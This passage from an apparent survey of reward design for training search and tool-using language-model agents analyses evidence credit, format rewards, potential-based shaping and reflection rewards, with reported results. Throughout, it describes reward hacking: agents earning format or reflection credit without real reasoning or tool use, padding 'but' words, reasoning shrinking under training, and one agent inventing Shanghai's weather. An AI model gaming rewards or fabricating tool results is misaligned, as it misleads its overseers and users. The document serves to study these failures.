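Training on the final answer alone scored 51.3. Crediting the query raised all three scores, including answer match, and raised evidence coverage the most. The gain over final-answer training was 3.1 points on average and 4.8 points on questions that need several documents. Huang and colleagues also shuffled the credits between rollouts and found that the benefit depended on crediting the search that earned it.

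Their whole-rollout version of answer match is close to the bonus that Jin and colleagues tested, except that correct answers can also earn it. Their version raised F1 on HotpotQA from 53.7 to 57.1 and left TriviaQA unchanged at 74.5. The two experiments used different models, final-answer scores and bonus sizes, so comparing them does not show why only one produced a gain.

The check on prerequisites helped little here, but a similar check was important in *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), which rewards an agent for finding support for separate statements about entities in the question. Without a check that the evidence connects to the final answer, a 4-billion-parameter agent learned to find entities that fitted individual statements but had nothing to do with the answer. Huang and colleagues compare retrieved text with a fixed list of passages, which makes their reward harder to game in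 this way.

*TSPO* (2026) doesn't need such a list. It credits the first search whose results contain the reference answer, so ordinary question-answer pairs are enough. The drawback is that earlier searches may have been essential. In the Burma question, the search that identifies the father makes it possible to find the dynasty, but the credit goes to the search that returns the dynasty's name.

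Liang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *OThink-SRR1*, report gains from a reward that depends heavily on retrieval. After each search, their agent writes a short summary of the useful facts, and the system removes the full documents. The reward has layers, and a rollout has to pass each one to reach the next:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Format incorrect | 0 |
| Format correct, but the last retrieved document lacks the answer | 0.1 |
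| The last document contains the answer, but its summary does not | 0.3 + up to 0.2 for few searches |
| The last document and its summary both contain the answer | 0.6 + up to 0.2 for few searches + F1 of the final answer |

The final answer counts only in the last row. An agent that finds the evidence, summarises it and then gives a completely wrong answer can still earn 0.8. An agent that finds the evidence, runs one more search to check an unrelated detail and then answers correctly gets 0.1 if the last search's results do not repeat the answer. These cases may be rare in practice, but they conflict with the aim of rewarding correct answers.

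On four datasets of multi-document questions, the 7B model averaged 36.3 percent exact match, compared with 35.4 percent for *ReSearch*, the best competing method. The 3B model reached 28.6 percent, compared with 25.1 percent for *Search-R1*. The 7B agent needed fewer searches per question than *ReSearch*, 2.35 instead of 3.42. But Liang and colleagues introduced the summaries and the reward together and did not train a version without the bonuses, so the summaries alone might explain the improvement.

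### Complete tool use

Many requests to a commercial assistant have no reference answer, which rules out both kinds of check described so far. Li, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, faced this problem at WeChat, the messaging service of the Chinese company Tencent. They trained a planner, which only decides which tools to call, and left the final answer to a separate model that they did not train. The planner could search the web and run code.

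Its reward is the share of N verdicts in which a judge model finds the sequence of tool calls complete. The total also includes penalties for repeated and incorrect calls, and a badly formatted rollout gets −1:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{format invalid} \\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{verdict}_i + r_{\text{repeat}} + r_{\text{error}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each verdict is 0 or 1, and the two penalties are zero or negative.

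In one example, a user asks for the temperature difference between Beijing and Shanghai. The agent looks up only Beijing's weather, makes up Shanghai's, and gives an answer. A judge that scores the answer accepts it, but one that scores the tool calls detects that the search for Shanghai and the calculation are missing.

Li and colleagues labelled 925 rollouts by hand to compare the two kinds of judgement. The judge agreed with the human labels 74.6 percent of the time on completeness and 65.3 percent of the time on the answer. The judge in this test had 235 billion parameters, while the one that supplied the rewards in training had 30 billion, so the training rewards may have been less accurate.

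The table compares the planners with agents that Li and colleagues trained on judged answers. Completeness is close to what the planners' reward measures, so a gain there is unsurprising. The last column is a better test because it compares final answers with reference answers on 855 Chinese factual questions.

| Model | Training reward | Completeness, normal requests | Completeness, hard requests | Answers matching the reference |
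|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Judged answer | 62.4% | 37.5% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Tool-use completeness | 70.2% | 45.4% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Judged answer | 69.6% | 44.4% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Tool-use completeness | 82.7% | 54.5% | 51.6% |

Better tool use did lead to better answers, but the new reward was not the only reason for the improvement. Before any reinforcement learning, the 8B planner already led the combined agent by 3.0 points on the factual questions because it had learned planning separately, and the final lead was 6.4 points. The baseline was also weak, since its judge had no reference answers. The experiment supports scoring tool use when reference answers are missing, but it does not show whether this would beat an exact-match reward when they are available.

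### Bonuses that cancel out

Reinforcement learning researchers encountered misleading step bonuses long before language models. Klassen (2016), in slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles near the start and collected the bonus on every lap.

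Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. For a search agent, the state is everything in the rollout so far. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

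where γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Moving to a better state earns a bonus, and moving back costs as much as the agent gained, apart from discounting.

Over a whole rollout of N steps, almost everything cancels. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign, when the agent enters the state, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes the sum as

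$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does, but the final potential depends on where the rollout ends, so it can favour one behaviour over another. In Grześ's example, one ending has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Without discounting, the shaped totals are 110 and 1,000, so the agent learns to prefer the ending with no true reward. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever a rollout ends.

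Ng, Harada and Russell proved that bonuses of this form leave the best behaviour unchanged. They also proved that any other bonus can change it in some tasks, unless the bonus only rescales the original reward.

Klassen's slides show the difference with a small version of the cycling problem. The cyclist moves along a row of positions, loses 1 point per move, and gains 100 for reaching the goal at the end. One scheme adds 3 points for each move forward, while the other uses a potential that rises by 3 with each position.

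| Move | No bonus | 3 for each move forward | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forward and back again | −2 | +1 | −2 |

The cyclist gains 1 from every round trip under the simple bonus, so it does best by never finishing. The potential-based bonus avoids this because the cyclist still loses 2 on each round trip, as it did originally.

A search agent can repeatedly collect a bonus in the same way. Suppose a question needs two documents, and the agent finds the first, repeats that search, finds the second and answers. In the last column, the potential is 0.25 for each needed document found so far and falls to zero at the end. There is no discounting.

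| Step | 0.25 for any needed document | 0.25 for a new needed document | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the first document | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Repeats the search | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds the second document | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Answers | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Total | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |

Under the first scheme, each further repetition adds another 0.25. The second scheme stops this, but a rollout that found both documents still ends with 0.5 more than one that found neither. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) likewise notes that the agent cannot collect a one-time bonus repeatedly, but that the bonus can still change which rollout scores higher.

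A true potential-based bonus has no effect in standard GRPO, which uses only each rollout's total reward. All rollouts in a group start from the same question, so the bonus changes every total by the same amount, and subtracting the group mean removes it. The bonus can speed up learning only if the algorithm uses the rewards of individual steps.

Some search agents are trained on step rewards that resemble a potential. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) generates an answer from the evidence available after each search and credits the search with the change in score. *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) similarly rewards each turn for the change in F1. Replacing these rewards with the final F1 lowered results by an average of 15.2 percent on multi-document questions and 3.9 percent on simpler ones. Without discounting, these changes add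 up to the final score minus the starting score. They do not cancel completely, but if every rollout starts from the same score, the total depends only on the quality of the final answer, which is what the designer wanted to reward.

The other bonuses in this section leave something else in the total:

| Intermediate term | What remains when the rollout ends |
|---|---|
| Sub-answer credit (Xie and colleagues) | Up to 0.5 for a correct answer with correct sub-answers |
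| Retrieval bonus (Jin and colleagues) | 0.1 for a wrong answer after a successful search |
| Layered bonuses (Liang and colleagues) | Up to 0.7 for evidence, summaries and few searches, on top of the 0.1 for format |
| Whole-rollout evidence credit (Huang and colleagues) | Up to 0.25 for the evidence found |

All four fail the condition. The theorem doesn't cover the extra credit that Huang and colleagues give to search queries, because that credit changes the advantages directly instead of the reward. Tool-use completeness fails at a more basic level because it replaces the final-answer term, leaving no original reward to preserve.

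A term that fails the condition loses a guarantee but is not necessarily harmful. Two of the four terms in the table raised accuracy in controlled comparisons. But each of them allows the reward to rise while accuracy falls. In the interleaved-reasoning reward, with λ_a set to 1 and the format term left out, a model that answers 56 percent of questions correctly and gives no correct sub-answers averages 0.46. A model that answers 50 percent correctly and gets every sub-answer right on those questions averages 0.50.

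## Paying for correct format

The format term rewards output that other software can read. A language-model agent acts by writing text, and the software has to read that text to carry out the action. In *Search-R1*, the system looks for a query between a pair of search tags. If the model leaves out a tag or writes the query as an ordinary sentence, the query never reaches the search engine. Many other agents write their tool calls in JSON, a notation for structured data, where one missing bracket can make a call unreadable.

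### What a format check tests

Jin and colleagues published the code of the check they used in their follow-up to *Search-R1*. It applies three rules to the whole rollout:

1. Every opening tag has a closing tag. There are four kinds of tag, for reasoning, searches, retrieved information and the answer.
2. The blocks come in the right order. The rollout starts with reasoning, which leads to a search or an answer. After a search comes the retrieved information, and then more reasoning. The answer comes last.
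3. Nothing but blank space stands between the blocks.

One format violation fails the whole rollout. An agent that makes three good searches and answers correctly still fails if it writes a word between two blocks. But the format check doesn't cover what is inside the tags, so an empty reasoning block followed by an empty answer passes. An agent that never searches can also pass.

Other designs give partial credit. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, gives 0.5 for a report inside answer tags, 0.2 for citations, 0.2 for reasoning blocks and 0.1 for at least one valid tool call. *DR Tulu* (2025) combines similar checks for the answer, a citation and a search query. In both, an agent that never searches cannot earn full format credit.

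*RODS* (2026), a method for agents that use tools over several turns, separates errors by type. A turn can have broken tags, an invalid call inside correct tags, or a valid call that fails when it runs. The reward is the share of turns without broken tags, plus the number of valid calls that failed divided by the number of all invalid or failed calls. If an agent takes ten turns, with one broken tag, one invalid call and three valid calls that fail, it gets 0.9 + 0.75 = 1.65 out of 2. Taken literally, the published formula gives 0 to a rollout in which every call succeeds, because it counts only invalid or failed calls as evidence that the agent tried a tool, though the training code presumably differs.

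Format errors can persist after a model has been trained on correct examples. In *VideoBrain* (2026), a model that selects frames from long videos still wrote extra tags, empty calls and broken JSON after supervised fine-tuning. *SearchArt* (2026) notes that even a minor error can make a call fail and invalidate a search agent's whole rollout.

Several papers measured the effect of training without a format reward. In *Agent World Model* (2026), which trains tool-using agents in synthetic environments, the format error rate stayed above 20 percent after 50 training steps, and task completion levelled off below 40 percent. With the reward, errors quickly became rare, and rollouts took about 27 percent less time.

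In *Maestro* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model learns to call other models and skills. Without the format reward, it often wrote both a search and an answer in a step that allowed only one. The system then could not run the tool, so the small model mostly answered by itself. Removing the format reward reduced accuracy more than removing the reward for correct answers, because an agent that chose its tools badly but wrote readable calls still got some help. In *MetaForge* (2026), a system that finds and builds its own tools, the format reward also mattered more than the other two auxiliary rewards on nearly all datasets.

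A program can also find the final answer only if the response uses the right format. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with each of three learned reward models, which are neural networks that score responses. With all three, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 32 percent to zero, while accuracy on harder competition problems rose. The model had settled on the wrong answer format for GSM8K. With a reward that extracted the number and compared it with the reference answer, GSM8K accuracy reached 95.3 percent.

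The same problem can look like a loss of ability. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose accuracy fell from 50.0 to 7.2 percent during GRPO training. The share of responses with an answer in the required format also fell, from 90.0 to 10.9 percent. Among those responses, accuracy rose from 55.6 to 65.7 percent, though the later figure is based on only about 35 of 320 responses.

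A correctness reward already includes some format reward, since an answer the scoring program cannot find gets no reward. A separate format term adds credit for wrong answers that the program can read, and for correct structure in the rest of the rollout.

### A format reward for search agents

In the follow-up, Jin and colleagues controlled the size of the format term with a single parameter, λ_f:

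$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{answer correct, format correct} \\ 1-\lambda_f & \text{answer correct, format incorrect} \\ \lambda_f & \text{answer wrong, format correct} \\ 0 & \text{answer wrong, format incorrect} \end{cases}$$

This weighted sum gives correctness a weight of 1 − λ_f and format a weight of λ_f. The table shows the rewards for the four values of λ_f that Jin and colleagues tried.

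| Answer | Format | λ_f = 0.2 | λ_f = 0.4 | λ_f = 0.6 | λ_f = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct | Incorrect | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong | Correct | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Wrong | Incorrect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the format weight λ_f is 0.5, a badly formatted right answer and a well-formatted wrong one get the same reward. Above 0.5, the wrong answer gets more. At 0.8, for example, an agent that wrongly answers "Houston" in the correct tags gets 0.8, while one that correctly answers "McComb, Mississippi" but leaves a stray word between two blocks gets 0.2.

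The parameter λ_f also sets how much correct format counts relative to correct answers. If a is the share of correct answers and f is the share of rollouts in the correct format, the average reward is (1 − λ_f)a + λ_f f. Raising f by one percentage point therefore adds as much reward as raising a by λ_f / (1 − λ_f) points, which is 0.25 points when λ_f is 0.2 and 4 points when it is 0.8.

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, each in a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruct version, trained further to follow instructions. They trained every model with PPO and with GRPO for up to 600 steps. If a run collapsed, they used the last version saved before the collapse. They kept the best λ_f for each size, which was 0.2 for the 3B and 14B models and 0.4 for the 7B models. The table shows average exact match on seven question-answering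 datasets.

| Size and algorithm | Base, answer only | Base, with format | Instruct, answer only | Instruct, with format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 0.303 | 0.389 | 0.325 | 0.334 |
| 3B, GRPO | 0.312 | 0.382 | 0.336 | 0.319 |
| 7B, PPO | 0.431 | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.370 |
| 7B, GRPO | 0.350 | 0.420 | 0.396 | 0.378 |
| 14B, PPO | 0.479 | 0.459 | 0.433 | 0.456 |
| 14B, GRPO | 0.462 | 0.491 | 0.446 | 0.471 |

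The format reward raised accuracy in eight comparisons and lowered it in four, so the results do not support Jin and colleagues' conclusion that it consistently improves performance. Accuracy fell for the 3B instruct model under GRPO, the 7B instruct model under both algorithms, and the 14B base model under PPO. Their conclusion that the reward particularly helps base models has clearer support, with an average gain of 4.0 percentage points for base models and 0.1 for instruct models.

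Their explanation is that base models follow instructions poorly, so they need to learn how to call the search engine. The results for the 3B base model fit this explanation. Under PPO, its accuracy rose by an average of 2.2 points on the three datasets of simpler questions and 13.4 points on the four whose questions require several documents. Under GRPO, the gains were 1.6 and 11.1 points. An agent that needs several documents usually has to write several readable searches, so format errors should lower its accuracy more.

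Each combination has only one score, so the changes of one or two points could be noise. The comparison also slightly favours the format reward, because Jin and colleagues chose the best of four settings for it, while the baseline had nothing to tune. Neither problem is likely to explain the three gains of 7 points or more.

They studied λ_f in more detail on the 7B base model under PPO. A small value did little, and a very large one reduced final accuracy, which they suggest was due to overfitting to the format reward. But this model had little to gain, and even the chosen value of 0.4 raised its average only from 0.431 to 0.434.

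Larger values of λ_f also made the training reward rise faster. Jin and colleagues interpret this as faster learning of well-formed searches. But some of the effect is automatic, because a larger λ_f gives more reward for correct format, which is the easiest part of the task to learn. The reward would rise faster even if the answers did not improve.

Other experiments found that strict format rules can hurt performance. In *MEM1* (2025), which trains agents to keep a compact memory during long tasks, a format error ended the agent's turn and took 1 point off its reward. Training converged faster, but the final exact-match score was 0.466, compared with 0.709 when the reward depended only on the answer. The agent also wrote less, with an average peak of 515 tokens instead of 640. *MEM1* hypothesizes that the penalty taught the structure quickly but kept the agent from exploring better ways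 to reason.

*PrAg-PO* (2026), a paper about training models on mathematics, reports that simple format bonuses often work best. One stricter rule allowed fewer than 70 characters after the final answer, to stop the model from continuing with gibberish, but it could make training collapse early. This rule and the *MEM1* penalty differ from Jin and colleagues' reward in several ways, so the results do not contradict each other. Together, they suggest that a format reward should require no more than the software needs.

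### Models learn format first

The format rules are the same for every question, but the correct answer changes. A model that follows the rules in some of its rollouts can therefore learn them from any question, even one it cannot answer.

Published training curves show that models learn the correct format faster than they learn to answer accurately. *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025) tracks each reward term separately while training a model to reason about places. The share of correctly formatted responses rises quickly to almost its maximum, but the accuracy reward keeps rising until near the end of training. In *Agent World Model*, the format error rate also fell to a low level early in training.

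Once every rollout has the correct format, the format term no longer affects GRPO's updates. Suppose λ_f is 0.2 and a group contains one correct and four wrong answers, all well formatted. The rewards are 1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which give advantages of +2.0 for the correct answer and −0.5 for the others. Scoring only correctness gives the same advantages. The format term matters again only if a rollout breaks the format. If that happens once in a group of five wrong answers, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.0 and the others get +0.5.

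The early rise in correct formatting can make a reward curve misleading. With λ_f at 0.4, an agent that improves from 20 to 100 percent correct format gains 0.32 in average reward without answering any more questions correctly. Gaining as much from correctness alone would require a 53-percentage-point increase in accuracy.

One response is to reward correct format only while the agent is learning it. *RODS* does this by training the agent on format and valid calls in the first of three stages. In the other two, the reward is the share of turns that the agent completes successfully.

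### Format credit for wrong answers

According to *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), people who train models often complain that the format reward reaches 1.0 during a cold start while accuracy stays at zero, and they ask whether they have found a bug. Verma answers that the incentive is working, since the model can already put a number in the required box but cannot yet solve the problems.

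GRPO makes this more likely. Most groups contain no correct answer at this stage, so differences in format determine their whole update. If two of five wrong answers have the correct format, they get an advantage of +1.22 each, and the other three get −0.82. Lowering λ_f from 0.2 to 0.01 doesn't change these advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Whether this early training helps depends on the task. A search agent needs readable queries to find information, so learning the format can lead to correct answers later. This may be why Jin and colleagues' smallest base model gained so much. By contrast, putting a number in a box does not help a model solve a mathematics problem.

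Even an agent with tools can earn format credit without using them, so format scores alone can rank a model that never calls tools above one that does. *ParaVT* (2026) trains models to call tools while they analyse videos. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL, kept a format score of about 0.85 throughout 520 training steps but made no tool calls. Another, Qwen3-VL, used tools in 14.4 percent of rollouts, but its format score rose only from 0.13 to 0.41.

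Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL to answer questions about charts, rewarding it only for correct format. The reward grew 4.7-fold, while accuracy grew only 1.1-fold. The gain in accuracy per unit of reward was 0.172 with the format-only reward and between 0.724 and 0.769 with rewards that took the answer into account.

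A larger model also compared the responses with those from before reinforcement learning and scored each from 0 to 10. The quality scores fell as the reward rose. The experiment is an extreme case because the model had no direct incentive to answer correctly. Most agents receive a mixed reward, but during a cold start the correctness term contributes so little that their training can resemble this experiment.

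### Tags without much reasoning

Many format checks require the model to write its reasoning between tags before it acts. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that this does not guarantee useful reasoning. They trained 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 instruct models on three simple games, and a 3-billion-parameter model on an online shopping task. They penalized outputs without the required reasoning and answer tags by 0.1.

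In one game, Bandit, the model chooses once between two options. Their names, such as Teacher and Engineer, hint at how risky and rewarding they are. A harder version reverses the hints. In Sokoban, the model pushes boxes to their targets over several turns. The table shows the average number of tokens in the reasoning block during training.

| Training step | Bandit | Bandit with reversed hints | Sokoban |
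|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.0 | 68.8 | 307.1 |
| 100 | 25.6 | 33.7 | 104.6 |
| 200 | 17.6 | 30.7 | 89.5 |

By step 200, the reasoning in Bandit was only about five tokens longer than in a version trained without reasoning. The reasoning shrank less when the hints were reversed. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that models keep reasoning longer when a task requires it.

They also tested whether reasoning helped models handle new versions of the games:

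| Trained on | Tested on | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Bandit with new names | 100.0% | 81.3% |
| Bandit | Bandit with reversed hints | 67.6% | 56.3% |
| Sokoban | Sokoban | 21.5% | 20.7% |
| Sokoban | Sokoban with new vocabulary | 18.8% | 26.2% |

Reasoning clearly helped in Bandit, yet training still shortened it. In Sokoban, reasoning made little difference on the original game and may have hurt performance when the vocabulary changed.

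Wang and colleagues suspect that the reward caused the model's reasoning to shrink. The reward depends on whether the model succeeds, so careful reasoning and lucky trial and error receive the same reward. Some rollouts with incoherent or invented reasoning still received high rewards. The paper suggests a small format penalty as one way to encourage structured reasoning, but its own training already included one, and the reasoning still shrank. A model can avoid such a penalty by writing a few words between the tags.

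Shorter reasoning is not always worse. These games offer few choices, so a trained model may need less thought to play them. But a high format score is no evidence that a model is still reasoning, or that its reasoning is sound.

### Penalties for broken structure

Some designs subtract points for bad format instead of adding them for good format. *LightSearcher* (2025), a method for search agents, scores incorrect format as −1 and correct format as 0. If this score is added to the other terms, it has the same effect under GRPO as a bonus of 1 for correct format, since the two differ only by a constant. The effect depends on the size of the gap between the scores and on which behaviour triggers the penalty.

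Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, used penalties to target two specific violations in medical question answering. Sometimes the model wrote its reasoning before the opening reasoning tag. At other times it put only the answer inside the tags. Asked how to treat a patient with itchy, watery eyes, one model's entire reasoning was a sentence naming ketotifen eye drops as the best treatment. The total reward is

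$$R = 1.0\,R_{\text{answer}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{leak}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{structure}}$$

The answer score is 1 for a correct answer in the correct format, 0 for a wrong answer in the correct format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The published formula does not cover a correct answer in the wrong format. A fixed structural penalty applies when the model writes more than a set number of words before the reasoning tag.

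To calculate the leak penalty, a second model converts the reasoning into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A program compares this vector with those for phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the highest similarity score exceeds a threshold, that score becomes the penalty.

Tarek and Beheshti trained two 3-billion-parameter instruct models on 1,000 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and tested them on 200 further MedQA questions and 200 health questions from another benchmark, MMLU-Pro. Violations are responses that break either rule.

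| Model | MedQA accuracy | MedQA violations | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, untrained | 41% | 3% | 18% | 30% |
| Llama-3.2, no penalties | 41% | 11% | 20% | 32% |
| Llama-3.2, penalties | 42% | 6% | 15% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5, untrained | 10% | 60% | 12% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5, no penalties | 34% | 23% | 19% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5, penalties | 40% | 5% | 19% | 20% |

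The penalties greatly reduced Qwen's violations on both tests. Llama's violations fell on MedQA but rose slightly on MMLU-Pro, where its accuracy also fell. With 200 questions per test, the accuracy differences between training with and without penalties could be due to chance.

The violation rate is also generous, because it uses the same detectors as the penalties. Both would miss a model that gave away the answer in different words. In a separate breakdown, structural violations fell from 13 to 2 percent, while answer leaks were already at 1 percent or less without the penalties. So most of the improvement there came from the simple word count.

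Penalties can also be graded. *ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains models to check scientific claims with visual tools, compares a coarse penalty for tool failures with one that separately scores malformed calls, failed calls, repeated errors and giving up after an error. With the graded penalty, the reward and the size of the updates changed more smoothly during training. The comparison covers only training curves, so it does not show that the graded penalty produced a more accurate model.

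## Rewarding how a reflection looks or reads

In the fragrance example, the agent's third search earned the reflection term because it checked a fact the agent already had. Scoring this term automatically requires a rule for what counts as a reflection. The simplest rules score only the reflection's text, by counting certain words, comparing it with a reference text, or having a second language model grade it. Other designs reward a reflection only if it improved the answer.

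### Counting reflection words

Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *REA-RL*, used a count of reflection words to counteract a reward term that favours short responses. They had added the brevity term so that a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, would solve mathematics problems in fewer tokens, but the model then largely stopped checking its work on easy problems. On the school problems of GSM8K, its reflection words fell from about one every 105 tokens to about one every 814. Its responses now averaged 420 tokens, so it wrote about one reflection word for every two responses.

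The reflection term counts four words: "wait", "alternatively", "check" and "but". Occurrences close together count as one, so "wait, wait, wait" gains nothing. The score depends on the density D, the number of reflection words divided by the number of tokens:

$$R_{\text{reflect}} = \min\left(0,\ \frac{D}{D_{0.2}} - 1\right)$$

D₀.₂ is the density below which a fifth of the responses in the training data fell, one reflection word per 225 tokens. A response of 900 tokens therefore needs four:

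| Reflection words in 900 tokens | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1 |
| 2 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 |

Deng and colleagues capped the score at zero to avoid encouraging overthinking, in which a model keeps re-examining an answer it has already found. They tested the cap by changing the threshold. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests and response length relative to the original model. Unlike the first version, the refined length term rewards only correct answers.

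| Reward terms | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 80.4% | 100% |
| Correctness | 81.2% | 102% |
| Correctness, length | 76.9% | 57% |
| Correctness, length, reflection (lowest tenth penalised) | 80.8% | 80% |
| Correctness, length, reflection (lowest fifth penalised) | 81.6% | 84% |
| Correctness, length, reflection (lowest two fifths penalised) | 81.0% | 97% |
| Correctness, refined length | 77.4% | 51% |
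| Correctness, refined length, reflection (lowest fifth penalised) | 82.1% | 72% |

The reflection term restored the accuracy lost with the length term. Requiring more reflection words made responses longer but no more accurate, which supports the cap. Reflection itself may not have caused the recovery, because the term also made responses about 40 percent longer than they were with the refined length term alone. A model that Arora and Zanette had trained to write shorter responses scored 79.2 percent at almost the same length, so length may not fully explain the recovery, but that model's training also differed in other ways.

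The easiest way to earn full marks is to write an ordinary solution and insert a "but" every 225 tokens. A 100-token response needs only one. Without a reflection word, the shortest correct response in a group loses 1 point, which cancels the 1 point it gains from the length term. A wrong answer can earn full reflection marks in the same way.

Deng and colleagues did not test whether the model padded its responses like this. The best model in the table used reflection words slightly less often than the original, averaging one per 110 tokens instead of one per 98, so training did not make them more frequent. But we can't tell from this average whether the words introduced real checks.

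### Similarity to a reference reflection

When a tool call fails, an agent can explain what went wrong before it tries again. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Failure makes the agent stronger*, trained models to do this by comparing their explanations with reference explanations. They broke correct rollouts in four ways: putting a call in the wrong order, repeating it, leaving it out, or giving it bad arguments. A language model then generated a made-up error message from the tool and drafted a diagnosis, which two annotators edited. This gave about 5,000 training and 1,000 test examples.

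The model's output can have three parts, each with its own score:

- **Diagnosis:** its similarity in meaning to the reference diagnosis, from 0 to 1.
- **Corrected calls:** 1 if every tool name and argument matches the reference, in any order, and otherwise 0.
- **Final message:** its similarity to the reference message, from 0 to 1.

The combined score S is a weighted average over the parts that the reference contains. With w for the weights and s for the scores,

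$$S = \frac{w_{\text{diag}}\,s_{\text{diag}} + w_{\text{call}}\,s_{\text{call}} + w_{\text{final}}\,s_{\text{final}}}{w_{\text{diag}} + w_{\text{call}} + w_{\text{final}}}$$

where a part missing from the reference drops out of both sums. The program then multiplies S by a factor F between 0 and 1. F falls when the output lacks a part that the reference has, adds a part that it lacks, or makes the wrong number of calls. If the calls are exactly right, these penalties can shrink.

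In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to register four tax documents, and the agent registers two and stops. The reference diagnosis is that the agent missed two calls and that each document needs its own call. Su and colleagues give the weights only as symbols, so the table uses invented values of 0.3 for the diagnosis, 0.6 for the calls and 0.1 for a final message. The reference in this example has no final message.

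| Output | Diagnosis | Calls | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good diagnosis, both missing calls | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Irrelevant diagnosis, both missing calls | 0.1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Good diagnosis, only one of the calls | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

The last output also loses some reward if it has the wrong number of calls. Even so, an agent can earn part of the reward by describing the right repair without making it.

When S × F falls below a small threshold, as it often does early in training, the reward is instead a weight times the similarity between the whole output and the whole reference. This gives the model a signal before it can produce exact calls, but it can also score a worse output above a better one. With a threshold of 0.1 and a weight of 0.5, for example, an output with an S × F of 0.05 and a similarity of 0.8 gets 0.4, while a better one with an S × F of 0.33 gets 0.33. Whether this happens in practice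 depends on the threshold and the weight, and the paper doesn't give values for these either.

Plausible text alone cannot earn the full reward, which requires the exact calls, but the diagnosis score is easier to get. In another example, an agent asks a tool for a plant's water level without giving the plant's location. The diagnosis is that the call lacked required arguments, and the remedy is to supply everything the documentation asks for. That diagnosis and remedy would fit almost any call with missing arguments, and the broken examples for wrong order and missing calls also contain calls with empty arguments. A few stock sentences might therefore score well on much of the data. Su and colleagues did not test for this.

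The trained models did become better at using tools. The table shows accuracy on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 11.0% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 16.3% | 20.8% |

On the paper's own test of broken calls, Llama's rate of successful repairs within five tries rose from 6.8 to 26.4 percent. Two existing training algorithms reached 20.8 and 20.5 percent with the same data, so most of the gain did not depend on the new algorithm. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the diagnosis score, and a reward for exact calls alone might have taught the same repairs.

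### A judge that grades the reflection

A judge model needs no reference text and can assess whether a reflection makes sense. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, use a strong model, such as GPT-4o, in a method they call RLERR. They first fine-tune a model on critiques of its own solutions, keeping only critiques that reach the correct answer. Then they train it with GRPO on about 17,000 competition mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem. The judge reads each rollout and applies five principles, in order of priority:

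1. **Truthfulness:** the reflection is right about whether the previous step was correct.
2. **Constructiveness:** it proposes a valid correction or next step.
3. **Specificity:** it locates the error.
4. **Substantiveness:** it checks the work rigorously, for example by deriving a formula again.
5. **Information gain:** it breaks a repetitive loop or opens a new line of reasoning.

The judge turns these into a single score from 0 to 10:

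| Score | What the reflection does |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Calls a correct step wrong, or a wrong step correct |
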